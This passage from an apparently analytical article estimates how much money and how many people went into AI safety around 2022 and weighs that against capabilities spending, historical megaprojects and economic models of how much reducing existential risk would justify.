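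Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, so 1% would be about 900 people. He then assumed that their work was 80% less useful than work aimed at AGI, which leaves the equivalent of about 190 dedicated researchers. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. If 1% of present-day safety work carries over instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 190 to 19.

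Some readers thought the 80% discount was too small. One argued that alignment needs people who concentrate on it, and guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70% of the valuable work despite being small. This reader also considered two of the dedicated field's contributions from 2019 alone more significant than the nine useful academic contributions Leech had listed from two decades. Leech replied that the nine were just examples he had come across. Another reader compared Leech's argument to saying that farm animal welfare is not neglected because many academics study animals.

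McAleese considered Leech's argument but settled on the $1 million mentioned above, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. He believed Open Philanthropy and similar funders already paid for most of the academic groups working on AI safety. Even his upper figure would raise the 2022 total by less than half. Leech did not think his argument changed the field's priority much, because safety work was still extremely small compared with investment in capabilities.

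### Safety spending as a share of world output and of capabilities spending

The table compares four totals for AI safety spending in 2022 with world output ($102.9 trillion) and with three estimates of capabilities spending. The $4 billion estimate covers DeepMind and generative AI companies, and the $12.5 billion estimate assumes that DeepMind accounted for 10% of the world total. The $37 billion estimate covers all AI research and development by American businesses. The last three columns show how many dollars were spent on capabilities for each dollar spent on safety.

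| Safety spending | Share of world output | Capabilities at $4 billion | At $12.5 billion | At $37 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants without FTX, $85 million | 0.00008% | 47 | 147 | 435 |
| All four funds, $117 million | 0.00011% | 34 | 107 | 316 |
| With company teams and small donors, $150 million | 0.00015% | 27 | 83 | 247 |
| The higher guess, $200 million | 0.00019% | 20 | 63 | 185 |

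Based on the $150 million total, the world spent about $1.50 on AI safety for every $1 million of output, roughly twelve times the share that Critch calculated about five years earlier.

The ratios in the last column are too high for a fair comparison. The $37 billion includes banks' fraud detection and carmakers' driver assistance, but the safety totals exclude the work those companies do to make these systems reliable. In the other two columns, capabilities spending was between 20 and about 110 times safety spending, using the safety totals that include FTX.

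Hilton's mistaken claim that $1 billion would be around 100 times safety spending is even further from the 2022 figures. The ratio is 20 using his own figure of $50 million for safety spending, and about 7 using $150 million. A ratio of 100 would require safety spending of $10 million, which is the bottom of Ord's range and close to Farquhar's forecast for 2017.

Hilton's central estimates for 2020 put capabilities spending at more than 200 times safety spending, compared with 83 times for 2022. This is weak evidence that safety spending grew faster than capabilities spending in those two years. Both capabilities figures assume that DeepMind's share of the world total was 10%, so they would miss growth that happened mainly at other companies. The 2022 safety total also includes $32 million from FTX, which was gone by the end of the year.

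Comparing safety spending with total spending at the same companies avoids the problem of defining the whole field. The midpoints of McAleese's ranges for team size imply that DeepMind and OpenAI together spent about $12.5 million a year on safety. Their total expenses in 2022 were $1.8 billion, so safety teams received about 0.7% of the money, or between 0.25% and 1.9% using the ends of his ranges. If heavy use of computing made each person cost three times as much as he assumed, the midpoint estimate would still be only about 2%.

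## How many people worked on AI safety in 2022

Two separate counts from late 2022 both came to about 400 full-time equivalents, including only people working to reduce existential risk from AI. Looser criteria for whom to include give a thousand people or more. The people in the field are easier to count than the money because many AI safety organisations list their staff on their websites.

### McAleese's list of organisations

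Earlier figures were mostly rough guesses. Vox reported that about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2020. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated 100, up from about 30 in 2017, by multiplying about ten research groups by about ten researchers each. He later said that the estimate was off the top of his head and missed the most recent year of growth.

In September 2022 Stephen McAleese listed the organisations he knew of that worked on AI safety and estimated how many full-time researchers each one had, including engineers and analysts. The best source was an organisation's own page of researchers. Otherwise he asked people who worked there, counted the authors listed on its safety publications or looked at LinkedIn, which was the least reliable option. The table shows his largest entries for technical research.

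| Technical researchers | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| People outside the listed organisations | 80 | 15–150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 |
| 16 smaller groups | 105 | 54–188 |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 |

The largest entry is the 80 people McAleese counted as working alone. He included everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, and did not work at any organisation on his list. Some were independent researchers. Others were doctoral or master's students, or participants in training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. A stricter count might exclude many of them because they were still learning the job. Without the 80, the technical total is 197.

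His figures for companies are also uncertain. He estimated here that DeepMind and OpenAI had 20 people each, but when he later estimated the cost of company safety teams in 2023, he put each of the two teams at 5 to 20 people.

The overall range of 99 to 558 is wider than it needs to be because McAleese added up all the lowest values and the highest values separately. If the errors are independent, the same entries give a range of roughly 200 to 375.

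He estimated that 86 people did non-technical work, with a range of 41 to 203. The largest groups, at 10 each, were at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He trusted this total less because non-technical work is harder to define and he had spent less time on it.

The two totals add up to 363, but McAleese rounded them to 300 and 100, which gives the familiar figure of 400. The rounding added 37 people, more than all the technical researchers he had counted at DeepMind and Anthropic. He thought the true number could be higher than his tables showed, since he had probably missed some groups, but he wrote that a conservative order-of-magnitude estimate was 100.

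### Corrections from readers

McAleese published the list on a forum where many of the people he counted could read it, and they objected to individual entries. The non-technical list changed the most.

| Non-technical entry | Early estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | removed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | removed |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | 4 |
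| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 5 | 10 |
| Rethink Priorities | missing | 8 |
| Open Philanthropy | missing | 5 |

Most of these entries changed by half or more, but the additions nearly made up for the cuts, partly by luck, so the non-technical total only fell from 93 to 86.

Some of the corrections were factual. McAleese removed two initiatives that had no full-time research staff, and a member of Rethink Priorities reported that its AI governance team had eight people. The estimate for CSET depended on how AI safety research was defined. One reader argued that CSET was not focused on AI safety and had well under 10 researchers who were. McAleese kept his estimate of 10 because he saw a core group of about five and another 20 to 30 people around them, who had published more than 20 works that year, about half of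 them on AI governance. Using lower figures for CSET and several other organizations, the same reader estimated a total of about 55 non-technical researchers.

Readers also found that the technical list counted some people twice. Four or five of the Alignment Forum's most prominent authors already worked at organisations McAleese had included, so he went through the authors one by one. Todd's revised figure was also 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

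A headcount weights everyone equally, although a few people may do much of the work. One reader cited Price's law, a rule of thumb that the square root of the number of contributors produces half the output, which would be 20 people in a field of 400. McAleese found that posts on the Alignment Forum fitted a similar rule, Lotka's law, in which the number of people who write X posts is C/X<sup>n</sup>. C, the number who wrote just one post, was about 80 over six months, and n was 2.3. The formula gives about 16 people with two posts and six with three, so roughly 70% of authors wrote only one. Posts are a poor measure of useful research, but the pattern suggests that adding or removing a few dozen occasional contributors would change the headcount more than it would affect the field.

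### Hilton's three methods

On 19 December 2022, 80,000 Hours published an estimate that 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. Hilton (2023) explained his method for the estimate in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* He counted only direct work, which excluded engineers who built AI systems that safety researchers might later use and people working on related problems such as preventing war between great powers.

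Hilton estimated the number in three ways and combined the results. First, he counted the staff and researchers listed for each organisation in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in AI safety, and judged how many worked directly on the problem. Second, he adapted Gavin Leech's 2020 estimate, which includes some academics outside the dedicated field. Third, he took McAleese's list and moved a few organisations between categories.

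| Method | Technical (90% interval) | Governance and strategy (90% interval) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 | 419 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical researchers, this is the cube root of 196 × 580 × 267, or about 312. The geometric mean suits estimates that may be wrong by a factor of two or more, because one very high value raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The ordinary averages are 348 and 111, which total about 460 people. Hilton's total was 419, which he rounded to 400.

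He gave a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. To combine the intervals, he assumed that each estimate was approximately lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. Under that assumption, the true number is as likely to be more than double the middle estimate as less than half of it, so the interval extends much further above 400 than below it.

The three methods are not fully independent because they all start from lists of organisations, and a small group missing from one list is likely to be missing from the others. AI Watch also contains out-of-date entries. In a later copy of the database, 6,172 of the 9,061 positions have no end date, so a person who left years ago can look the same as a current employee. The AI Watch and McAleese totals (347 and 348) agree partly by coincidence, since AI Watch's governance figure is nearly twice McAleese's and its technical figure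 is much lower.

Without Leech's method, the geometric means are 229 and 111, for a total of 340 people rather than 419. The other 80 or so are included because Hilton gave some weight to the idea that academics outside the field contribute to it.

Hilton also estimated how many people supported this work in roles such as operations. He calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff at the organisations in AI Watch with enough data and applied it to the whole field. This gave 770, which he rounded to 800, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is very uncertain. But if 800 is roughly right, including support staff would triple the total to 1,200, a larger change than resolving any of the disagreements about individual organisations would make.

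### From 300 to 400 without new people

Between August and December 2022, the estimate on the 80,000 Hours page rose by a third, from 300 to 400. Hilton attributed the increase to a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. The August estimate used only the AI Watch database, took Hilton three or four hours, and had a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. The new estimate took about two days and added the other two methods.

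All of the increase was in technical researchers, who went from about 200 of the 300 in August to about 300 of the 400 in December. Treating the two editions of the page as a time series would therefore give 50% growth in technical safety research in four months. Comparisons between counts by different people have the same problem. McAleese's 277 is nearly three times the "fewer than 100" that a presentation gave for 2021, but some of that difference must come from his longer list.

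The field was very small with either 300 or 400 people, and Hilton did not try to make the estimate more exact because he thought the difference would not change anyone's decision.

Some readers found even that hard to believe, and one asked how AI safety could have been near the top of effective altruism's agenda for most of a decade and still have only 300 people. Hilton answered that his definition was strict and that the movement was small. He guessed that it had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom 1,000 to 2,000 focused on existential risks or the distant future. If all 300 belonged to that group, they would make up 15% to 30% of it. He did not think this was low, given the other causes people in that group worked on.

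Figures from the effective altruism movement are similar. McAleese reported that in 2021 the movement had about 2,000 highly engaged members, 450 of whom were working on AI safety. The other counts cover a somewhat different group, since a company's safety researchers may have no connection with effective altruism. But a total of several thousand dedicated researchers would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

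### Leech's objection

The strictest counts leave out people whose work makes AI safer but who do it for other reasons. In the earlier worked example, based on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, academics contributed as much as about 190 dedicated researchers, after an 80% discount.

Leech's argument depends on overlap between capabilities and present-day safety research, and between present-day safety and AGI safety research. The first overlap is easy to accept, since robustness research serves both. The second is more controversial, but the argument requires only that some work on current systems carries over to AGI. Leech pointed out that interpretability, which he called transparency, was central to 6 of 11 proposals for aligning AGI in a recent summary and was also very popular in universities. His examples of useful academic work included inverse reinforcement learning,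 in which a computer infers a goal from observed behaviour.

The 80% discount accounted for academia's weaknesses, such as paperwork, pressure to publish quickly and a habit of reporting only good results. Leech wanted a lower bound, so he deliberately ignored academia's strengths, such as access to government money and a much larger number of senior researchers who can train students. To avoid counting anyone twice, he assigned all dedicated safety work to the dedicated field, including the perhaps one third that took place at universities.

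Most replies were about relevance. One reader was unsure how much less useful research is when the people doing it are not thinking about catastrophic risk. This reader thought the loss might be only 10% but would not have been very surprised by 98%. With Leech's number of academics and a share of 1%, a 10% loss leaves about 840 full-time equivalents and a 98% loss leaves 19. The academics would match the 300 or so technical researchers in the dedicated field in 2022 only if the loss were less than about 70%.

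Readers also doubted particular lines of research. One objected to formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. The reader argued that nobody can yet write a specification for recognising kittens, let alone for not manipulating people, so there is nothing to check a program against. Another reader, who was introducing AI models into hospital radiology departments, believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did nothing to show how the models work.

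The example of the radiologists' supplier, however, supported Leech's view on robustness. Models failed on hospital images that differed from their training images, and every company selling such models had a strong commercial reason to fix this. This reader therefore thought that much of the dedicated field's work on current models, including some at Anthropic and Redwood Research, was not neglected at all.

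Even if academic work is relevant, a single total for "AI safety" can hide a shortage, because it adds up people who cannot replace one another. Suppose that a safe AGI must be both robust and aligned with what people want. If thousands of academics work on robustness and almost nobody works on alignment, the work on robustness does not make up for the lack of work on alignment.

Leech later summed up the discussion by saying he thought the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. That seems fair. Some outside work clearly helps, so the dedicated headcount understates the total useful effort. But the size of the correction depends almost entirely on a discount that nobody has measured, so it could add a handful of people to the 400 or more than double the total.

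### Safety's share of AI papers

Published papers offer a check that does not depend on a list of safety organisations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's map of scientific literature, which groups papers by how they cite one another. They looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of being given a fixed one).

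Researchers estimated the size of the AI safety literature using a map that groups research papers into clusters. They searched for keywords such as "adversarial example", "interpretability" and "human feedback", and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the keywords and at least half of the papers were about AI. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and kept 13 clusters. They then checked a random sample of papers from each and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% were relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers. The map had more than 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI, so the safety clusters held about 0.8% of those papers.

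Some papers in the clusters are irrelevant. Adjusting for the share of each cluster that Toner and Acharya judged relevant leaves about 12,700 papers, or 0.7%. But the method misses safety papers in other clusters, and Toner and Acharya searched for only three kinds of safety research.

Few of these papers were about existential risk. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a computer read it as a speed limit sign. Much of the reward learning research was meant to make robots more responsive to their users. Toner and Acharya also found one cluster about AGI, superintelligence and the risks of AI. They judged 41% of its 1,268 papers, which included works of futurism, relevant to AI safety. That is about 520 papers, or 0.03% of the AI total.

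CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition. It counts research on making AI systems work in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects, which includes work on bias, fairness, testing and user training. ETO staff labelled a set of articles by hand, then wrote simple rules for recognising safety articles from keywords and other clues. They kept the rules that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they picked out as safety research. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a model on that set, and used the model to classify all the English-language AI articles in its database.

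ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The annual number grew by 315% over the period. If it grew at a steady rate, about 9,000 of the articles appeared in 2022. The 400 people McAleese and Hilton counted in the dedicated field would have had to write more than 20 articles each to account for them, so nearly all the authors must have been people outside that count.

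ETO's broad definition is also narrower in places than the one used to count the 400 people. It normally leaves out research agendas, theoretical work on ethics and most public policy research, though an AI governance researcher might spend the whole year on these. Alignment Forum posts are also unlikely to appear in a database of scholarly articles. Some of the 400 people may therefore have written none of the 9,000 articles.

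*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a widely read consensus paper, gave a similar figure, stating that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were on safety. It cited the CSET study and ETO's data, and Acharya was one of its co-authors, so its range does not independently confirm the other figures. The paper used the range to show how little work went into reducing risks that included human extinction, but most of the publications counted are about more ordinary failures.

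ETO's later *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, still about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too. In its most recent figures, for 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. Over the same years, researchers published more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models alone, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

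The share is higher at the leading conferences. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risk that people lose skills to AI or become addicted to it, finds about 600 safety papers in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main conferences on computational linguistics, or 9% of the papers there. By 2025 there were more than 2,000, or 12%. These conferences publish research on machine learning methods, while ETO's total also includes many papers that apply AI to other subjects, where safety rarely comes up. This count again uses a broad definition of safety.

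A small project in 2026 used a narrower definition of safety research. It had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019, and put fairness, factual accuracy and general reliability in separate categories. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in the first two conferences of 2026, though a language model's judgement of an abstract is not very reliable. The project also found that only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. The proportion fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. Counting the staff of safety organisations may have been a reasonable way to measure the field in 2019, but by 2026 it missed most of the people writing safety papers for these conferences.

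### One rule for safety and capabilities

The table lists the main counts for 2022 in order of size. The last row multiplies Leech's figure of about 100,000 academic AI researchers by ETO's 2%, on the rough assumption that safety's share of researchers equals its share of papers.

| Who counts | People |
|---|---|
| Technical researchers at the organisations on McAleese's list | 197 |
| The same, with independent researchers and students | 277 |
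| Technical and non-technical researchers (McAleese, before rounding) | 363 |
| People working directly on existential risk (Hilton) | about 400 |
| The same, with support staff (Hilton) | about 1,200 |
| Academics working on AI safety in ETO's broad sense | about 2,000 |

The ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers varies less than the table suggests if both groups are counted by the same rule. Strict counts give the ratio of ten to one mentioned earlier, and broad counts give 100,000 to 2,000, or fifty to one. The ratio of 250 to one compares a broad count of capabilities researchers with a strict count of safety researchers. Even at the leading conferences, where safety was best represented, there were about ten other papers for every safety paper in 2022.

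The value of one more researcher is much less certain. In the simple model of neglectedness described earlier, each newcomer would achieve a fifth as much if the field had 2,000 people rather than 400. The larger number is appropriate only if one thinks that work on bias and adversarial examples will help to control an AGI.

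## Comparison with other fields and with what the risk would justify

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, roughly 300 times as many as worked on AI safety in 2022. Comparisons like this are a poor guide to how large the AI safety field should have been. To estimate how much spending would be justified, economists start from what people would pay to avoid the risk.

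### Large projects and other global problems

The table compares AI with two American projects and two other global problems. The American projects are shown as shares of US output in the year listed. The rest are shown as shares of world output in 2022, although the climate and pandemic figures are from about 2024.

| Effort | Year | Spending in that year | Share of output | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
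| NASA | 1966 | $5.9 billion | 0.7% (US) | 411,000 (1965) |
| Apollo alone | 1966 | $3.0 billion | 0.4% (US) | – |
| Manhattan Project | 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.4% (US) | 125,000 |
| Climate finance | about 2024 | $1.6 trillion | 1.6% (world) | – |
| Climate philanthropy | about 2024 | $6–10 billion | 0.006–0.01% (world) | – |
| Preventing the worst pandemics | about 2024 | under $10 billion | under 0.01% (world) | – |
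| AI capabilities research | 2022 | $4–37 billion | 0.004–0.04% (world) | several thousand to 100,000 |
| DeepMind and OpenAI | 2022 | $1.8 billion | 0.002% (world) | about 1,250 |
| AI safety | 2022 | $150 million | 0.00015% (world) | about 400 |

The 0.4% for both projects comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). It dates the Manhattan Project's peak to 1946, but that cannot be the peak year for spending. Monthly accounts from the official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), show $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. The 1944 spending was still 0.4% of US output, which was about $225 billion that year.

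The 0.8% share sometimes given for Apollo is for NASA's whole budget. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) puts NASA's share in the mid-1960s at just over 0.7%. Estimates of Apollo's total cost depend on what they include. The Congressional Research Service cites $19.4 billion, while The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overheads.

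US output was about $26 trillion in 2022. Worldwide funding for AI safety equaled 0.0006% of that, and the Manhattan Project's share at its peak was nearly 700 times as large. DeepMind and OpenAI were also small, at 0.007% of US output, but AI development soon grew much larger. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that the Manhattan Project's share of output would equal $122 billion a year and NASA's $244 billion. They projected that US spending on AI hardware would average about $230 billion a year without any government project.

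The comparison of worker numbers also depends on who is counted. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the atomic bomb by August 1945, almost four times the peak workforce, because so many left and had to be replaced. Most of them built or ran the uranium and plutonium plants. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and its related sites had a couple of thousand people at most. AI safety in 2022 had about a fifth as many people as Los Alamos.

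The climate and pandemic figures are rough totals from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. Climate finance is a poor comparison for AI safety spending because much of it is investment in assets that earn money for their owners, such as solar farms. Philanthropy is a closer comparison. Donors gave between 50 and 85 times as much to climate causes as the four main funds gave to AI safety in 2022. They gave about $1 billion to pandemic prevention, nearly nine times as much as to AI safety.

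### Ice cream and the Biological Weapons Convention

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord wrote that humanity spends more on ice cream every year than on ensuring that its own technologies do not destroy it. He also noted that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

Ice cream sales come to tens of billions of dollars a year, so Ord's first comparison would hold even if he had missed most of the spending on safety. It shows that the world could easily afford to spend far more on safety and had other priorities, but not how much more would be right. Another billion dollars for AI safety is worth spending only if there is something useful to spend it on, whereas people enjoy the last billion dollars' worth of ice cream as much as the first.

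The comparison with the weapons treaty is more helpful. Ord proposed a budget of $80 million a year for the treaty, close to what the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons receives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, include his proposal in a list of measures for the US government to fund. The chemical weapons organisation does a similar job, so its budget is some guide to what inspecting laboratories and investigating suspected breaches would cost. AI safety has no similar established organisation whose budget could serve as a guide.

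Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo have a different weakness, which is that people remember these projects because they worked. Between the 1973 oil crisis and 2008, the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy research, more than on Apollo ($98 billion) or the Manhattan Project ($22 billion). Yet observers generally consider the energy programmes of the 1970s less successful.

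The Congressional Research Service suggests some reasons. The atomic bomb and the Moon landing were single, clear goals, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap fuel and a clean environment, and private companies had to want the results. AI safety is more like energy research in both respects, because researchers disagree about what would count as success and AI companies would have to adopt whatever methods the researchers found.

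### How many researchers would be enough

When Hilton published his estimate of 400 people, a reader asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the number to grow to 500 or to 500,000. Stephen McAleese answered in October 2025 that a few thousand full-time workers seemed a "minimally sufficient number". He based this on other technical problems, which he listed in a discussion of his updated headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025):

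- the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19, with about 2,000 researchers and 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics;
- the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres;
- ITER, an international fusion experiment, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists and 5,000 workers in total;
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators elsewhere.

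McAleese acknowledged that choosing a comparison was difficult, since the number of people involved ranges from one for the law of gravitation (Isaac Newton) to about 400,000 for Apollo. He chose projects that were technical, fairly recent and focused on a specific challenge. An earlier commenter had compared AI safety with climate work using a government count of "green jobs", but another reader objected that most of those jobs are not in research.

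The evidence that a few thousand people would be enough for AI safety is thin. McAleese got his figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are approximate. ITER is still under construction, so it is not yet evidence that 2,000 engineers and scientists are enough to make fusion work. The vaccine's developers built on decades of earlier research by people who are not in the count. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand people, which fits McAleese's range, but its scientists started with a well-developed theory of nuclear fission. If AI safety is less well understood than these problems were, a few thousand people may be too few, or extra people may not help until someone has a better idea.

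One reader replied that a few thousand researchers might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many. This is reasonable, because a thousand unnecessary researchers would cost several hundred million dollars a year, which is very little compared with the damage from a catastrophe that more researchers could have prevented.

### The value of removing a 1% risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), instead starts from the monetary value placed on a life. US government agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure comes from how people respond to small risks. Suppose workers will take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year if it pays $1,000 more. Together, ten thousand such workers receive an extra $10 million a year, and on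 average one more of them dies.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual output per person in the United States, about $85,000. If the danger falls within the next two decades, the $100,000 can be spread over 20 years. That comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per person, which Jones rounds down to 5%. Spread over ten years, it would be more than 10%.

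Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The virus posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output by limiting their activity. His point was that people had accepted a large loss to reduce a risk smaller than 1%, though he did not claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $10 million figure may not apply to a risk this large. Studies usually cover risks of around 1 in 10,000, and 1% is a hundred times that. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one. Jones's model allows for this because each further dollar of lost consumption reduces well-being more than the last.

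The $100,000 is also the value of removing the risk completely. If a programme removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth $10,000 a person, and if it removed none, it would be worth nothing. Jones expressed this in a formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the best share of output to spend, δ is the risk, v is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones set v at 180, since $10 million is about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. He set δ at 1% and η at 0.01, so the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, and s is almost the same.

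With η at 0.01, a 10% increase in spending would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.999%. Jones thought it plausible that spending would have at least this much effect, but he had no data to measure it. If η were a tenth as large, the best share would be about 0.18%.

### When nobody knows whether spending works

Jones then built a fuller model in which the effect of spending changes with the amount spent. In his main case the risk is 1% without any spending, and half of it will remain whatever anyone does. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of the other half. If the country spends a share s of its output each year for ten years, the remaining risk is:

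0.5% + 0.5% × (½)<sup>10s</sup>

Spending 10% of output a year, for instance, adds up to one year's output and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones found that the best share in this case was 15.8% a year, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk could be removed, the best share was 5.9%.

Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the part of it that could be removed ranged from none to all, and spending a year's output could remove from 0% to 99% of that part. He also varied the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the time available from 5 to 20 years. In a second set of runs, he gave future generations as much weight as one more population the size of today's. In a third, he let the risk go as high as 10%.

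| | Main set | With future generations | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of output | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which spending nothing is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which the best share is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

In the main set, the best share was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. It was above zero but below 1% in fewer than 2% of the runs. A small programme was so rarely best because of the model's assumption that the first dollar does only slightly more good than the billionth. In the simple model of neglectedness described earlier, by contrast, the first dollars do by far the most good, so a small programme is worth having even if a large one is not.

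The percentages also depend on the ranges Jones chose. He treated all values within each range as equally likely because he had no better way to weight them, so the 65.1% is not the probability that spending 1% of output would be wise.

A more serious problem is that the model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but count the cost of a ten-year programme as if it lasted one year. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about 1.6 years' output, or $134,000 a person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. If all ten years are counted, even the first dollars spent in Jones's main case cost more than they are worth, so the best share is zero.

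This error does not affect the $100,000 estimate, but it makes the conclusion depend even more on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case is pessimistic about this and implies that $30 billion of American spending would remove less than a thousandth of the removable risk. If the first $30 billion would do much more than this, as it might in a field that has received so little funding, some spending is easily justified.

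### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Shulman and Thornley applied similar reasoning to a list of policies to argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes even if they care only about their own citizens. Many earlier arguments relied on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley thought such arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which voters would reject.

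Shulman and Thornley began with Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one disaster in that time, or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley assumed that such a disaster would kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of less than 9 billion. On these assumptions, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, the same figure that Jones used for AI alone.

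Shulman and Thornley's proposed policies include vaccine research, monitoring waste water for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expected the policies to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefits come later than the costs, they discounted this by 7% a year for ten years, which gave $646 billion, still well above the cost.

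These assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley's best guess was that the policies would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the department's standard value of $11.8 million per life saved and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The calculation also leaves out lives saved in other countries. If several governments shared the cost, they could justify policies that would be too expensive for the United States alone.

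The weakest step is the claim that the policies would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, they asked readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours and claimed that the policies would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but is not evidence for it. They had a better argument for pandemics, which have a historical record of a kind that AI lacks. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that bad per century. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic policies would cost.

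They allowed up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the total on their list, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. Most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, where governments have expensive things to buy, such as vaccines and protective equipment. Even so, $10 billion over the decade would average $1 billion a year, nearly seven times what the world spent on AI safety in 2022.

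The AI part also needs to achieve much less to be worth its cost. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion is justified if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 points, which is a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. Someone who doubts most AI safety research could still accept that if they believed that a catastrophe was possible and that the research would not make it more likely.

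### Doubts about the risk and about absorbing the money

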